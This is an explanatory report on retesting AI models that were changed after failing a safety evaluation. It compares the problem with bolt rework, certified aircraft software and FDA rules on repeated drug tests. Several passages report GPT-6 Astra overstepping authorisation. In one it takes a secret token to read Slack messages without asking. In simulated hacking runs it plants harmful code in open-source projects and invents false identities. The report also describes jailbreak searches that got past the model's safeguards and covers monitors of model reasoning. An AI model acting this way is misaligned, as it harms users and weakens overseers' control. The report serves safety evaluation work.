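# Re-verifying AI models that were modified after failing a safety evaluation

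## Failed safety evaluations, dispositions and re-verification: the basic terms

Re-verification means testing a product again after someone has changed it because it failed. Here the product is an AI model, and the test it failed is a safety evaluation, which examines what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The results inform the decision whether to release the model. A developer whose model fails can release it anyway, restrict its use, reject it, or modify it and test it again. Modifying it is appealing when a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a pass after the change may mean either that the fault is gone or only that the test no longer reveals it.

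Much of the vocabulary comes from manufacturers, who faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. But an AI model is a more unusual product than a manufactured part, so it helps to know first how models are made.

### From training run to released product

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has had little training in how to behave.

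In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they don't. Sometimes people judge the outputs, but for mathematics or code an automatic check may be enough. To the extent that a model acquires habits such as refusing to help with a weapon, asking before deleting a file and admitting that a search tool is broken, it does so largely at this stage.

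Developers save a model's weights repeatedly during training. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and what the public knows as one model is a long series of checkpoints. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so models routinely fail tests, are modified and are retested well before any formal decision about release.

The checkpoint an evaluator tests may differ from the one the developer ships. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model on 3 September 2026, covers several versions. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release checkpoint, two configurations with safeguards, and a "helpful-only" checkpoint, a version without the usual refusals.

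Developers may test a helpful-only checkpoint that they don't intend to sell, because refusals can hide a model's ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, and OpenAI uses a score of 80%, an expert baseline, as its warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies between the two scores, so the test doesn't settle whether it reaches the warning line. Testing a helpful-only checkpoint measures ability more directly, but its weights differ from those of the model that users will get. Such a checkpoint also may not exist yet. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers may train a model to be useful and to refuse at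 the same time, in which case they have to build the helpful-only version specially.

Users rarely interact with a model such as GPT-5 on its own. They usually use a system such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Safeguards can therefore be built into the model's weights, like a trained habit of refusal (model-level), or added outside them (system-level). OpenAI's system-level safeguards for GPT-6 Astra include a fast classifier that picks out conversations touching on biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which can block a dangerous answer. A separate monitor inspects Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. OpenAI also has access programmes that reserve the most sensitive uses for people it has vetted.

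These outer layers greatly change what the product does. On a set of tasks requiring a working demonstration of a software attack, Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access tier for vetted security defenders. Anyone reporting that "the model" passed or failed needs to specify the checkpoint and the outer layers around it. If a developer publishes the weights for download, anyone can run a copy without the outer layers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall the copies.

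### Three kinds of failure

Whether a model fails an evaluation depends on the acceptance criterion, a result set in advance that the model must reach to pass. Criteria cover quite different things, and "failure" includes at least three situations that call for different remedies.

In one of them the model is too capable for the protections its developer has in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra reached it. In one assessment, OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser, under rules that forbade them to offer it any ideas. After 29 hours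 it had a working attack, but against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took it another 12 hours. The result called for stronger safeguards even though the model had no defect and did what the experts asked very well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delaying parts of the model's development and release while the company built and tested those safeguards.

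A model can also fail because of what it tends to do, regardless of what it is able to do. It may deceive its users or take actions that nobody authorised. To estimate how often Astra would do so, OpenAI had it produce the next step, in a simulation, of 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious, which OpenAI defines as conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, the user wanted to know why duplicate notifications were appearing, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking. On the same tasks, the monitor flagged 73 results from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as serious. OpenAI released Astra. However, it withheld a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its conduct on scope, authorisation and honesty about its work, as Rai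 reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

Another kind of failure occurs when someone defeats a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI attacked Astra together with its safeguards, first with known jailbreaks and then with automated searches for new ones. The known jailbreaks caused no material setback, but the searches found more that got the model to help develop software attacks. OpenAI added mitigations and continued to test them. A model with this kind of weakness may behave faultlessly with ordinary users, because the weakness is in the safeguards and shows only when someone attacks them.

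Bowen and colleagues argue for testing models both with and without their protections, mainly because the danger of weak protections depends on what the model can do without them. A model that readily agrees to dangerous requests but lacks the skill to help with them may still be safe to deploy, although its compliance is a warning about more capable successors. A model with dangerous skills and dependable refusals may be suitable for restricted use through the developer's own servers, but publishing its weights would be reckless. If the skills are dangerous and the refusals weak, the developer should not deploy the model in any form until it has better safeguards.

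Their scheme is useful, but it doesn't cover tendencies, because it deals with whether a model helps a malicious user. The person with the duplicate notifications had asked for nothing dangerous, so the model had nothing to refuse, and OpenAI would have learned nothing about the token from a perfect record on refusals.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though everyday speech often treats them as the same. Verification establishes whether a product meets its stated criterion, and validation establishes whether it is fit for its intended use. A bolt can match its drawing to a hundredth of a millimetre and still be wrong for a seaside bridge because the designer didn't account for salt.

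The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that an AI model's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in real-world use. This is partly because many common capability tests are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and because test questions sometimes appear in the training data.

For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, after planting an easier target nearby that the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort and without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. If the criterion had been "no attacks on the planted target", Astra would have met it.

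The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, investigated the same concern by simulating difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and acted maliciously. Its methods across these tests included slipping harmful code into other people's open-source software and inventing false identities to win over the maintainers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra could not reach any real system, and it often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be a simulation, so these figures may overstate what it would do in real use, though the institute could not yet tell. Even so, nobody could have predicted the 60 runs from Astra's score of zero on the planted target, and OpenAI cautions that this score does not establish that Astra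 would respect every boundary in real use.

Strictly speaking, re-verification tests only whether the modified model now meets the criterion, not whether it is safe to use. If the criterion was a poor proxy for safe use before the modification, it is no better afterwards, and it may well be worse because people have since been working to make the model pass it.

### What to do with a failed product

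In quality engineering, a disposition is the decision about what to do with a product that failed. Suppose a factory has promised bolts 12 mm thick and a batch comes out at 11.7 mm. The customer might agree to take them as they are, which is called a concession. A glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a concession as permission to use or release a product that does not conform to its requirements, generally within set limits and for an agreed time or quantity. The factory might instead sell the bolts for a less demanding use, which engineers call regrading, or scrap them.

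The factory might instead correct the bolts, either by reworking or by repairing them, and the trade's distinction between the two matters a good deal for AI. If the factory plates the bolts until they measure 12 mm, it has reworked them, and they now meet the specification. If it supplies a sleeve that takes up the slack, it has repaired them. The joint holds, but the bolts are still 11.7 mm thick. Craig Cochran, a quality auditor, wrote in the trade magazine *Quality Digest* in 2002 that a reworked product is the same to the customer as one that was right the first time, while a repaired one may not carry the same warranty.

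Rework may change more than the fault it is meant to correct. According to a note in the international quality vocabulary's definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces on its *Rework* page, rework can affect or change parts of the product.

Whether a change to a model counts as rework or repair depends on what the criterion covered. Suppose a model is vulnerable to a jailbreak, and the developer adds a filter that blocks the harmful answers. If the criterion applied to the whole system, and the system now meets it, the change is rework. If the criterion required the model itself to refuse, the change is a repair, and the weights are as faulty as before. Both kinds of criterion are in use. OpenAI runs many of its tests without system-level safeguards, to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour meets its bar, and runs others on the model and its safeguards together.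 If a developer announces a fix without naming the criterion, outsiders cannot tell whether the weights have improved.

Cochran adds that the retest must use the product's original requirements, since checking against easier ones amounts to regrading. The same applies to a model that passes its second evaluation because someone relaxed the requirements after the first. That decision may be defensible, but the developer should record it as a concession or a regrading.

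From a failed evaluation to a finished record, the work runs in this order:

1. Confirm the failure. Tests break too: in September 2026 OpenAI had to correct Astra's published scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the evaluation.
2. Decide on the disposition.
3. If the decision is to modify, change the weights, the safeguards around them, or both.
4. Choose the tests to repeat, which means the failed one and any others whose results the change could have upset.
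5. Retest the modified version against the original criteria.
6. Look for hidden faults, in case the model has learned to pass the test and kept the behaviour.
7. Record what failed, what changed, which checkpoint and safeguards the evaluators tested, and who authorised the release.

Developers rarely complete the list in one pass. If they find a fault at step 6, they return to step 2 with a model that has already been through one round of correction.

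## How verifying a trained model differs from verifying an engineered component

An engineer who changes a certified component can usually work out which earlier test results the change might have invalidated, and repeats only those tests. Nobody can do this reliably for a trained model. Certified aircraft software is a good comparison because, like a model's weights, it is not a physical object, and regulators have spent decades deciding how to check it.

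### A one-character fix in a certified program

Developers of civil aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA issued in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the consequences of a failure, from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers must satisfy more objectives at the higher levels.

In a hypothetical example, a program must sound a horn whenever the aircraft is at or below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The developers break this into smaller requirements: read the altitude, compare it with 500, read the gear switch, and sound the horn. They write code for each one and record which lines serve which requirement. NASA recommends the same practice in its software handbook, and describes a table that engineers can use to find what implements a requirement or why a piece of the design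 exists.

The developers then test each requirement and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. A line that no test reached may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or code that does something not required. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for the horn: 400 feet with the gear up (horn sounds), 600 feet with the gear up (silent) and 400 feet with the gear down (silent).

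Suppose a later test at exactly 500 feet produces silence because the programmer wrote "less than" where the requirement said "at or below". The correction adds one character, but the developers still carry out a change impact analysis before retesting. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this analysis as a way to determine how far the modification extends, what it affects and what verification the modified program needs. A companion FAA circular, *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), lists what to examine, including tools, hardware, configuration data, interfaces, and any unmodified requirements, design and code that the change affects.

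Suppose the altitude comparison also triggers an entry in a maintenance log. The developers repeat the tests of the comparison, the horn and the log. The code that reads the gear switch doesn't use the comparison's result, so its earlier test results still hold, as do the autopilot's. The developers can justify skipping these tests because their records show no path from the changed line to the code they cover. Without those records, they would have to retest everything or guess which tests to repeat.

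### The same steps applied to a trained model

The horn's requirement fits in a sentence, and anyone can tell whether the program has met it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) observed that developers need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic without relying on outside data. For example, a judge can apply OpenAI's "reasonable user" definition of serious misconduct case by case, but no programmer could turn it into a line of code. Even when a developer writes many rules for a model, its behaviour in most situations may still depend on what the training examples happened to teach it.

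Tracing requirements to parts is harder still. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined whether a neural network could satisfy the objectives of DO-178C and concluded that the traceability objectives are not achievable. The code that runs a network is short and simple, since it does little more than multiply and add. The network's behavior depends on its weights, and nobody chose an individual weight to satisfy a particular requirement, so the developers cannot record which weights implement which requirement.

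Structural coverage fails in a more misleading way. The horn program takes different routes through its code for different inputs, so a line that no test has run can reveal a gap in the tests. A network performs the same operations on every input, so one test can meet the coverage objective, and meeting it reveals almost nothing about how the network behaves. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code.

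They did find a workable approach for Level D, the second-lowest level. The objectives for low-level requirements, which cause most of the difficulty, do not apply at that level, so a developer can write ordinary requirements for the whole function and test against those. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe an example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins and the FAA agreed on how the company could show compliance within the existing rules. The function is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. The approach is workable because so little depends on the network, which makes it a poor precedent for a model that failed an evaluation of severe risks.

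The inputs also differ. The horn program may receive billions of different altitude readings, but its code treats every reading above 500 feet alike, so one or two tests can stand in for all of them. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible prompts of only 20 tokens, and no line of code shows which of them the model will treat alike. The UK AI Security Institute had to run GPT-6 Astra with both versions of its instructions to find out how much a more explicit rule about internet access would change its behavior, because nobody could have worked this out from the weights.

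Changes to a model also spread, and a very small network is enough to show why. Suppose it warns of obstacles using two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1:

- first unit = *a* − *b*, or 0 if that is negative
- second unit = *a* + *b*, or 0 if that is negative
- output = 2 × first unit + 1 × second unit

The network gives a warning when its output exceeds 0.8. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.9, the units output 0 and 1, and the network's output is 1.0. Suppose the resulting warning is a false alarm. An engineer lowers the last weight from 1 to 0.6, which reduces the output to 0.6 and stops the false alarm. But the second unit contributes to the output for nearly every input, so the change also affects other cases. For a real obstacle at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3, the output falls from 1.2 to 0.88. The network still gives the warning, but the output now exceeds the threshold by only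 0.08 instead of 0.4. If the engineer had lowered the weight to 0.4, the output would have been 0.72 and the network would have missed the obstacle.

Anyone can find the side effect by hand in a model with six weights. A large language model has billions of weights, and a round of training may adjust all of them.

Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were writing about the prediction systems of their day, which combined many input signals. If the values of one signal shifted, the model's use of all the others might change too, and the same held for changes to training settings, data selection and almost anything else. The slogan is stronger than their argument, which was only that the other parts *may* change. They based it on experience maintaining such systems and ran no experiment to measure the effect. Experiments are needed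 to determine how far a particular fix spreads through a modern model, and those on fine-tuning have since found unintended side effects.

Fixes outside the weights avoid some of the problem. If a developer adds a filter and leaves the model alone, comparing the files will prove that the weights haven't changed, so earlier results for the model by itself still apply. Only the results for the whole system are in doubt. But this advantage can diminish over time. Sculley and colleagues warn about stacking a second model on a first to correct it, because the second comes to depend on the first one's particular errors. Improving the first model later can then make the combination worse.

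### Proving something about a network

Formal verification is another way to check a network, besides testing. It uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tried.

Take the obstacle network with its original weights, and suppose the engineer wants to prove that it gives a warning whenever *a* is between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. One method, interval bound propagation, carries the smallest and largest possible values forward through the network:

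1. The first unit, *a* − *b*, is smallest at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and largest at 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
2. The second unit, *a* + *b*, is smallest at 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and largest at 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.
3. The output is therefore at least 2 × 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0 and at most 2 × 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.2.

Since 1.0 is above the threshold of 0.8, the network warns for every pair of readings in the region. The region contains infinitely many pairs, so no amount of testing could have established this.

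The bound is sound but loose, because the output never falls below 1.2 in this region. The method gives 1.0 because step 1 uses *b* = 0.3 and step 2 uses *b* = 0.1, but *b* cannot have both values at once. This looseness matters after the engineer's repair because, with the last weight at 0.6, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. That is below the threshold, so the proof fails. The repaired network still warns everywhere in the region, where its true minimum output is 0.88, but this method cannot prove that it does.

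Each layer adds to the looseness. An exact method avoids this by handling each combination of active and zero units separately. Two units give four combinations, but 300 units give up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Good tools rule out most combinations early, and exact methods have handled networks of a few hundred units, about the size engineers have proposed for aircraft collision avoidance. Tools that combine exact and approximate reasoning can prove properties of much larger image classifiers, usually that a slight change to a given picture won't change its label.

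The engineer also has to state the property as a condition on numbers, and more computing power would not remove this obstacle. "The output stays above 0.8 in this region" is such a condition, but "the model does not help anyone build a weapon" and "the model does only what its user authorised" are not. An engineer could in principle prove that the model still refuses after small changes to one dangerous prompt, but the proof would not cover a prompt that asked for the same thing in different words.

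### Certifying an update in advance

One line of work applies the same mathematics to the weights instead of the inputs, which is closer to what re-verification needs. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer who updates a model in a safety-critical setting has to evaluate all of it again, which is often prohibitively expensive. They look for a range of weight settings within which the model is guaranteed to keep a result it has already achieved.

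In the obstacle network, suppose the engineer wants to keep the warning at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.3. If the last weight stays between 0.6 and 1.0, the output for those readings stays between 0.88 and 1.2, and the network warns. The engineer can then use any training method to remove the false alarm. If training pushes the weight to 0.4, a final step moves it back to 0.6, the nearest permitted value. The network no longer gives the false alarm but still gives the real warning, which the engineer knew before training would be preserved.

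Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do this for many weights at once. Each weight gets its own permitted interval, and together the intervals form a box with one dimension per weight. An optimisation procedure enlarges the box for as long as interval bounds can show that every setting inside it meets the requirement. Finding the largest such box is intractable, so the procedure finds a smaller one that it can certify. The guarantee holds for any training method and any new training data, even data chosen by an adversary.

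In every experiment, the requirement was accuracy on an earlier task. The only whole network the team certified was a small one, with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, that recognises handwritten digits. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they trained the full network on the first task, then updated and certified only the classifying part at the end. In the language experiments, they froze the language models, which represented each text as a list of numbers called an embedding, and certified a single linear layer that used the embeddings to classify texts as hateful or harmless, or by sentiment.

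The method added a modest amount of computing time. Learning two digit-recognition tasks took about 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to search for the box, against 16 seconds for ordinary training. The bigger drawback was that the model became less able to learn. In the hardest version of the digit test, where the model has to tell apart a growing set of digits without being told which task they belong to, a plain box left so little room for learning that accuracy on the second task was only 20%. When the team used a sample of the future data to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73% but varied widely between runs.

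By definition, the method works only if the starting weights already meet the requirement, which limits its use on a model that has failed an evaluation. It can keep the model passing the tests it already passed while the developer works on the one it failed, but it cannot certify the repair itself. If the box excludes every setting that would remove the fault, the developer has to give up either the guarantee or the repair.

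The guarantee also concerns an average. The team measures accuracy on a held-out sample and adds a margin for sampling error, about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. This is valid if future inputs come from the same source as the sample. Someone hunting for a jailbreak chooses inputs because they are unusual, so a model could keep its certified average accuracy and still be vulnerable to a new attack. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues hope that publishers of open models could use such boxes to preserve alignment when others fine-tune their models. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that the method can preserve the accuracy of a small trainable part on top of a large frozen one. They acknowledge that the bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and that the early layers of a deep enough network may end up practically frozen.

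### Learning assurance

Aviation bodies have shifted much of their scrutiny from the code to the data and the training, without waiting for proofs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it comprises the planned, systematic steps that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component should then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with disturbances and work on new data.

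Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and validating it, making a W. The developer freezes the trained model, converts it to run on the aircraft's hardware and shows that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour. The developer must also give a numerical estimate of how well the model's performance will carry over to new data.

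This scheme keeps traceability, but instead of linking requirements to lines of code, the developer documents how each version of the model was produced, from the raw data through the training runs to the final weights. An engineer investigating a fault can use this record to find, for example, a badly labelled batch of images, but not to determine which weights carry the fault or what else will change when someone retrains the model without that batch. The scheme also keeps a form of impact analysis. If the developer changes the hardware or software on which the model runs, EASA expects an analysis of which assurance objectives to reassess, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

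A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, has been turning these ideas into a standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C, the middle of the five levels. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, although a qualified model may carry reports of known problems. This is a stricter position than most AI developers take.

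Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the FAA objects to the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model and would like more on evaluating the finished one. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

None of this is settled yet. An early ballot on the standard drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page on the committee's work lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. The comment period closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular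 areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* notes that the first proposal leaves generative AI, which includes chatbots, for a later extension. EASA (2026) has also consulted on technical guidance that adds coverage of reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, with comments due by 12 August.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's existing safety rules to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. It calls for developers to give a reasoned argument, with supporting evidence, that a component is safe enough for its role in the vehicle.

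These methods make failures less likely and easier to investigate when they occur. But none of them gives a model developer reason to believe that a given change did not affect a given behaviour, so the developer cannot use the horn engineer's shortcut.

### How deep the difference goes

The horn program makes conventional software look easier to verify than it usually is. Like trained models, large programs have requirements that nobody wrote down, more possible inputs than anyone could test, and parts that interact in ways their developers did not foresee. Sculley and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Such faults can occur without machine learning. Even in aviation, the FAA recommends that developers of the most critical software consider runtime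 protections, since analysis beforehand may not be adequate. Approved aircraft software can also remain in service with open problem reports. Trained models are worse than conventional software in all these respects, often much worse, but the difference is one of degree.

The missing trace makes a trained model different in kind from a conventional program, at least for now. If a program's developers have neglected their records, someone can still read the code and work out what depends on what, though this may take months and, for a sprawling old system, may not be worth the money. Reading a model's weights in the same way would not tell anyone which of them produce a refusal. A developer who skips a test after retraining a model is relying on experience with similar changes, whereas the horn engineer can point to the structure of the program. Experience may be a good guide, but it is weakest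 when the change is of a new kind, as a fix for a newly discovered fault often is.

A developer can copy a model checkpoint exactly, as with conventional software, and ship the same weights that the evaluators tested. This makes models easier to verify than bolts in one respect. No two bolts are identical, so a factory that tests some of a batch has to infer the quality of the rest.

However, a test result holds only for copies of the model tested. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to detect false answers. They tried 36 recipes, each a fixed combination of base model, data and settings, and ran every recipe 59 times with a different random seed, a number that determines, for example, the order of the training examples. With one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but about one run in five fell below the required level, and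 several did little better than chance. Almost no model scored near the average, which lay between the two groups. Publishing the seed doesn't ensure that others can reproduce a model, because the same seed can produce a different one on other hardware or with other software versions.

These detectors were far smaller than a frontier model, and few laboratories would repeat an expensive training run 59 times to learn their own failure rate. Still, the result supports the FAA's complaint about the draft standard. A developer can fully document a training process, follow it exactly, and still get a bad model. If a developer retests a repaired checkpoint and then runs the same repair again for the release version, perhaps to include some late data, it releases a different model from the one that passed.

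## Confirming that the failure is real

A failed result can come from a fault in the model or in the test, and the developer should find out which before changing anything. Retraining a sound model wastes money and may introduce a fault, because changing the weights to fix one behavior can affect others. Wrongly blaming the test is worse, because the developer then releases a faulty model.

### Causes of a false failure

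Most large evaluations rely on an automatic grader, often a second language model, to judge whether each response is safe. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared such a grader with human judgements. The grader flagged 37.9% of the safe responses as violations and passed 16.4% of the hazardous ones. These error rates depend heavily on the kind of response being graded. The same grader flagged only about 11% of all responses to requests without a jailbreak, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses everywhere. A developer therefore has to measure the grader's errors on the kind of response that produced the failure.

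People can confirm that a failure is real by labelling a sample of responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Their labels also need checking, because reviewers can disagree. When nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, Maple and colleagues found a reliability of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement) on whether a response was unsafe, but only 0.63 on how much it helped the user do harm.

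Running the grader again is a weaker check, because it only tests whether the grader is consistent, and a consistent grader can still be wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026), an audit of failures by AI agents, replayed known solutions 225 times through model graders, and the verdicts never varied.

Grader errors also accumulate, because jailbreak tests commonly count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, the chance of at least one flag in 100 safe responses is 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying an attack's success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that are right. After this correction, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison was the weakest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

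A second cause is the test environment. A program called a harness presents the tasks, runs the model's tools and collects its answers, and a wrong setting in it can change every score. For example, on 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of health advice, "to correct for a misconfiguration". It had published the original scores 19 days earlier. OpenAI did not explain in the notice what the misconfiguration was or whether it had raised or lowered the scores. Nothing in the notice suggests that the error affected the release, but in a test with a pass mark it could have reversed the verdict.

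One setting can also change a HealthBench comparison considerably. On the version for clinicians, Astra's corrected score is 64.7 with a penalty for long answers and 68.2 without it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5 with the penalty. Leaving the penalty off for Astra alone would have increased its lead from 4.2 points to 7.7. This mistake is hypothetical, since OpenAI hasn't described the real one.

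Reading the full transcripts is the best way to find environment faults. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for 150 recorded failures by AI agents that operate websites and desktop software. They judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of cases the grader had rejected an acceptable result, and in 4.7% the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The error rate ranged from none of 24 verdicts on one benchmark to more than a fifth on two others. These benchmarks tested ability, so error rates in safety evaluations may differ.

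A quicker check is to run a solution already known to be correct. If the test rejects it, the test is broken. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats a score of zero over many trials as a warning of a broken task or grader, but the warning can be false. In *ProbeAgent*, every agent failed the same nine environments, yet all nine accepted their reference solutions.

Ambiguous items are harder to catch because everything runs as intended. The same audit examined 20 environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format. Some required exact spacing that the instructions never mentioned. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to examine 168 benchmarks and found critical problems, including ambiguous design, in over 25.7% of the tasks. For a safety item,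 the developer can ask several qualified people what a good response would be, without showing them the model's response. If they disagree, the item is faulty, and the developer should repair or drop it for every model, including those that passed.

The last cause is chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave the same small models 440 unsafe requests five times. The scores varied enough that a researcher's conclusion might have depended on a lucky run. Developers can turn the randomness off, but then they test a setting that many users won't have.

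Suppose the limit is 5 failures in 100 trials, and a model truly fails 4% of the time. It should pass, but it will exceed the limit in about 21% of runs. Nobody can tell from the logs whether a result was due to bad luck, so bad luck is an easy excuse for an unwelcome result.

### When a laboratory may discard a failure

Drug manufacturers face the same temptation, and their regulator has a firm rule about it. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers any result outside a product's acceptance criteria.

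The laboratory first looks for its own mistakes, if possible before anyone throws away the tested solutions. A supervisor reviews the method with the analyst, then checks the raw data, calculations and instruments. If they find a clear error, such as a spilled sample, a retest replaces the result, but the laboratory keeps the original data and an explanation. Otherwise, the firm begins a full investigation, which covers production and may include retests, often by a second analyst.

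The firm may discard a failure only if someone has observed and documented an event in the test that can reasonably explain it. If the investigation finds no cause and doesn't confirm the failure, the result still counts in the decision on the batch.

FDA inspectors found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the earlier failures. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. A firm must set the maximum number of retests beforehand and may not change it in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

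In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc.*, a 1993 case about a drug manufacturer's testing, Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that a result outside the limits is not a batch failure if an investigation traces it to laboratory error. He also held that the investigation must begin before the retesting, and that passing retests do not remove an unexplained failure from the record. He accepted neither side's position. The government had argued that any single result outside the limits was a batch failure unless the firm could invalidate it, while Barr wanted to count only failures that further tests had confirmed.

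When Barr's laboratory found no cause for a failed chemical test, two more analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch as long as the average was within the limits. The court rejected this two-out-of-three rule because the amount of retesting has to depend on the history of the product and the batch. It ordered Barr to recall several batches and to stop distributing 24 products until the company had validated them. According to a trade report, The Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*, the FDA added parts of the ruling to its guide for laboratory inspections within months.

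For one of the recalled batches, Barr had tested ten tablets of aspirin with codeine, and one contained 64.8% of the intended codeine, below the 75% minimum. Barr ran fifty more tests, all of which passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered a recall. The test was meant to detect unevenness, and most tablets in an uneven batch may be good, so the fifty passes did not contradict the failure. Rare misconduct by a model is similar. If OpenAI replayed the simulated task in which Astra read Slack messages without asking, fifty clean runs would indicate that the conduct was uncommon, but they wouldn't show that the first result was a test error.

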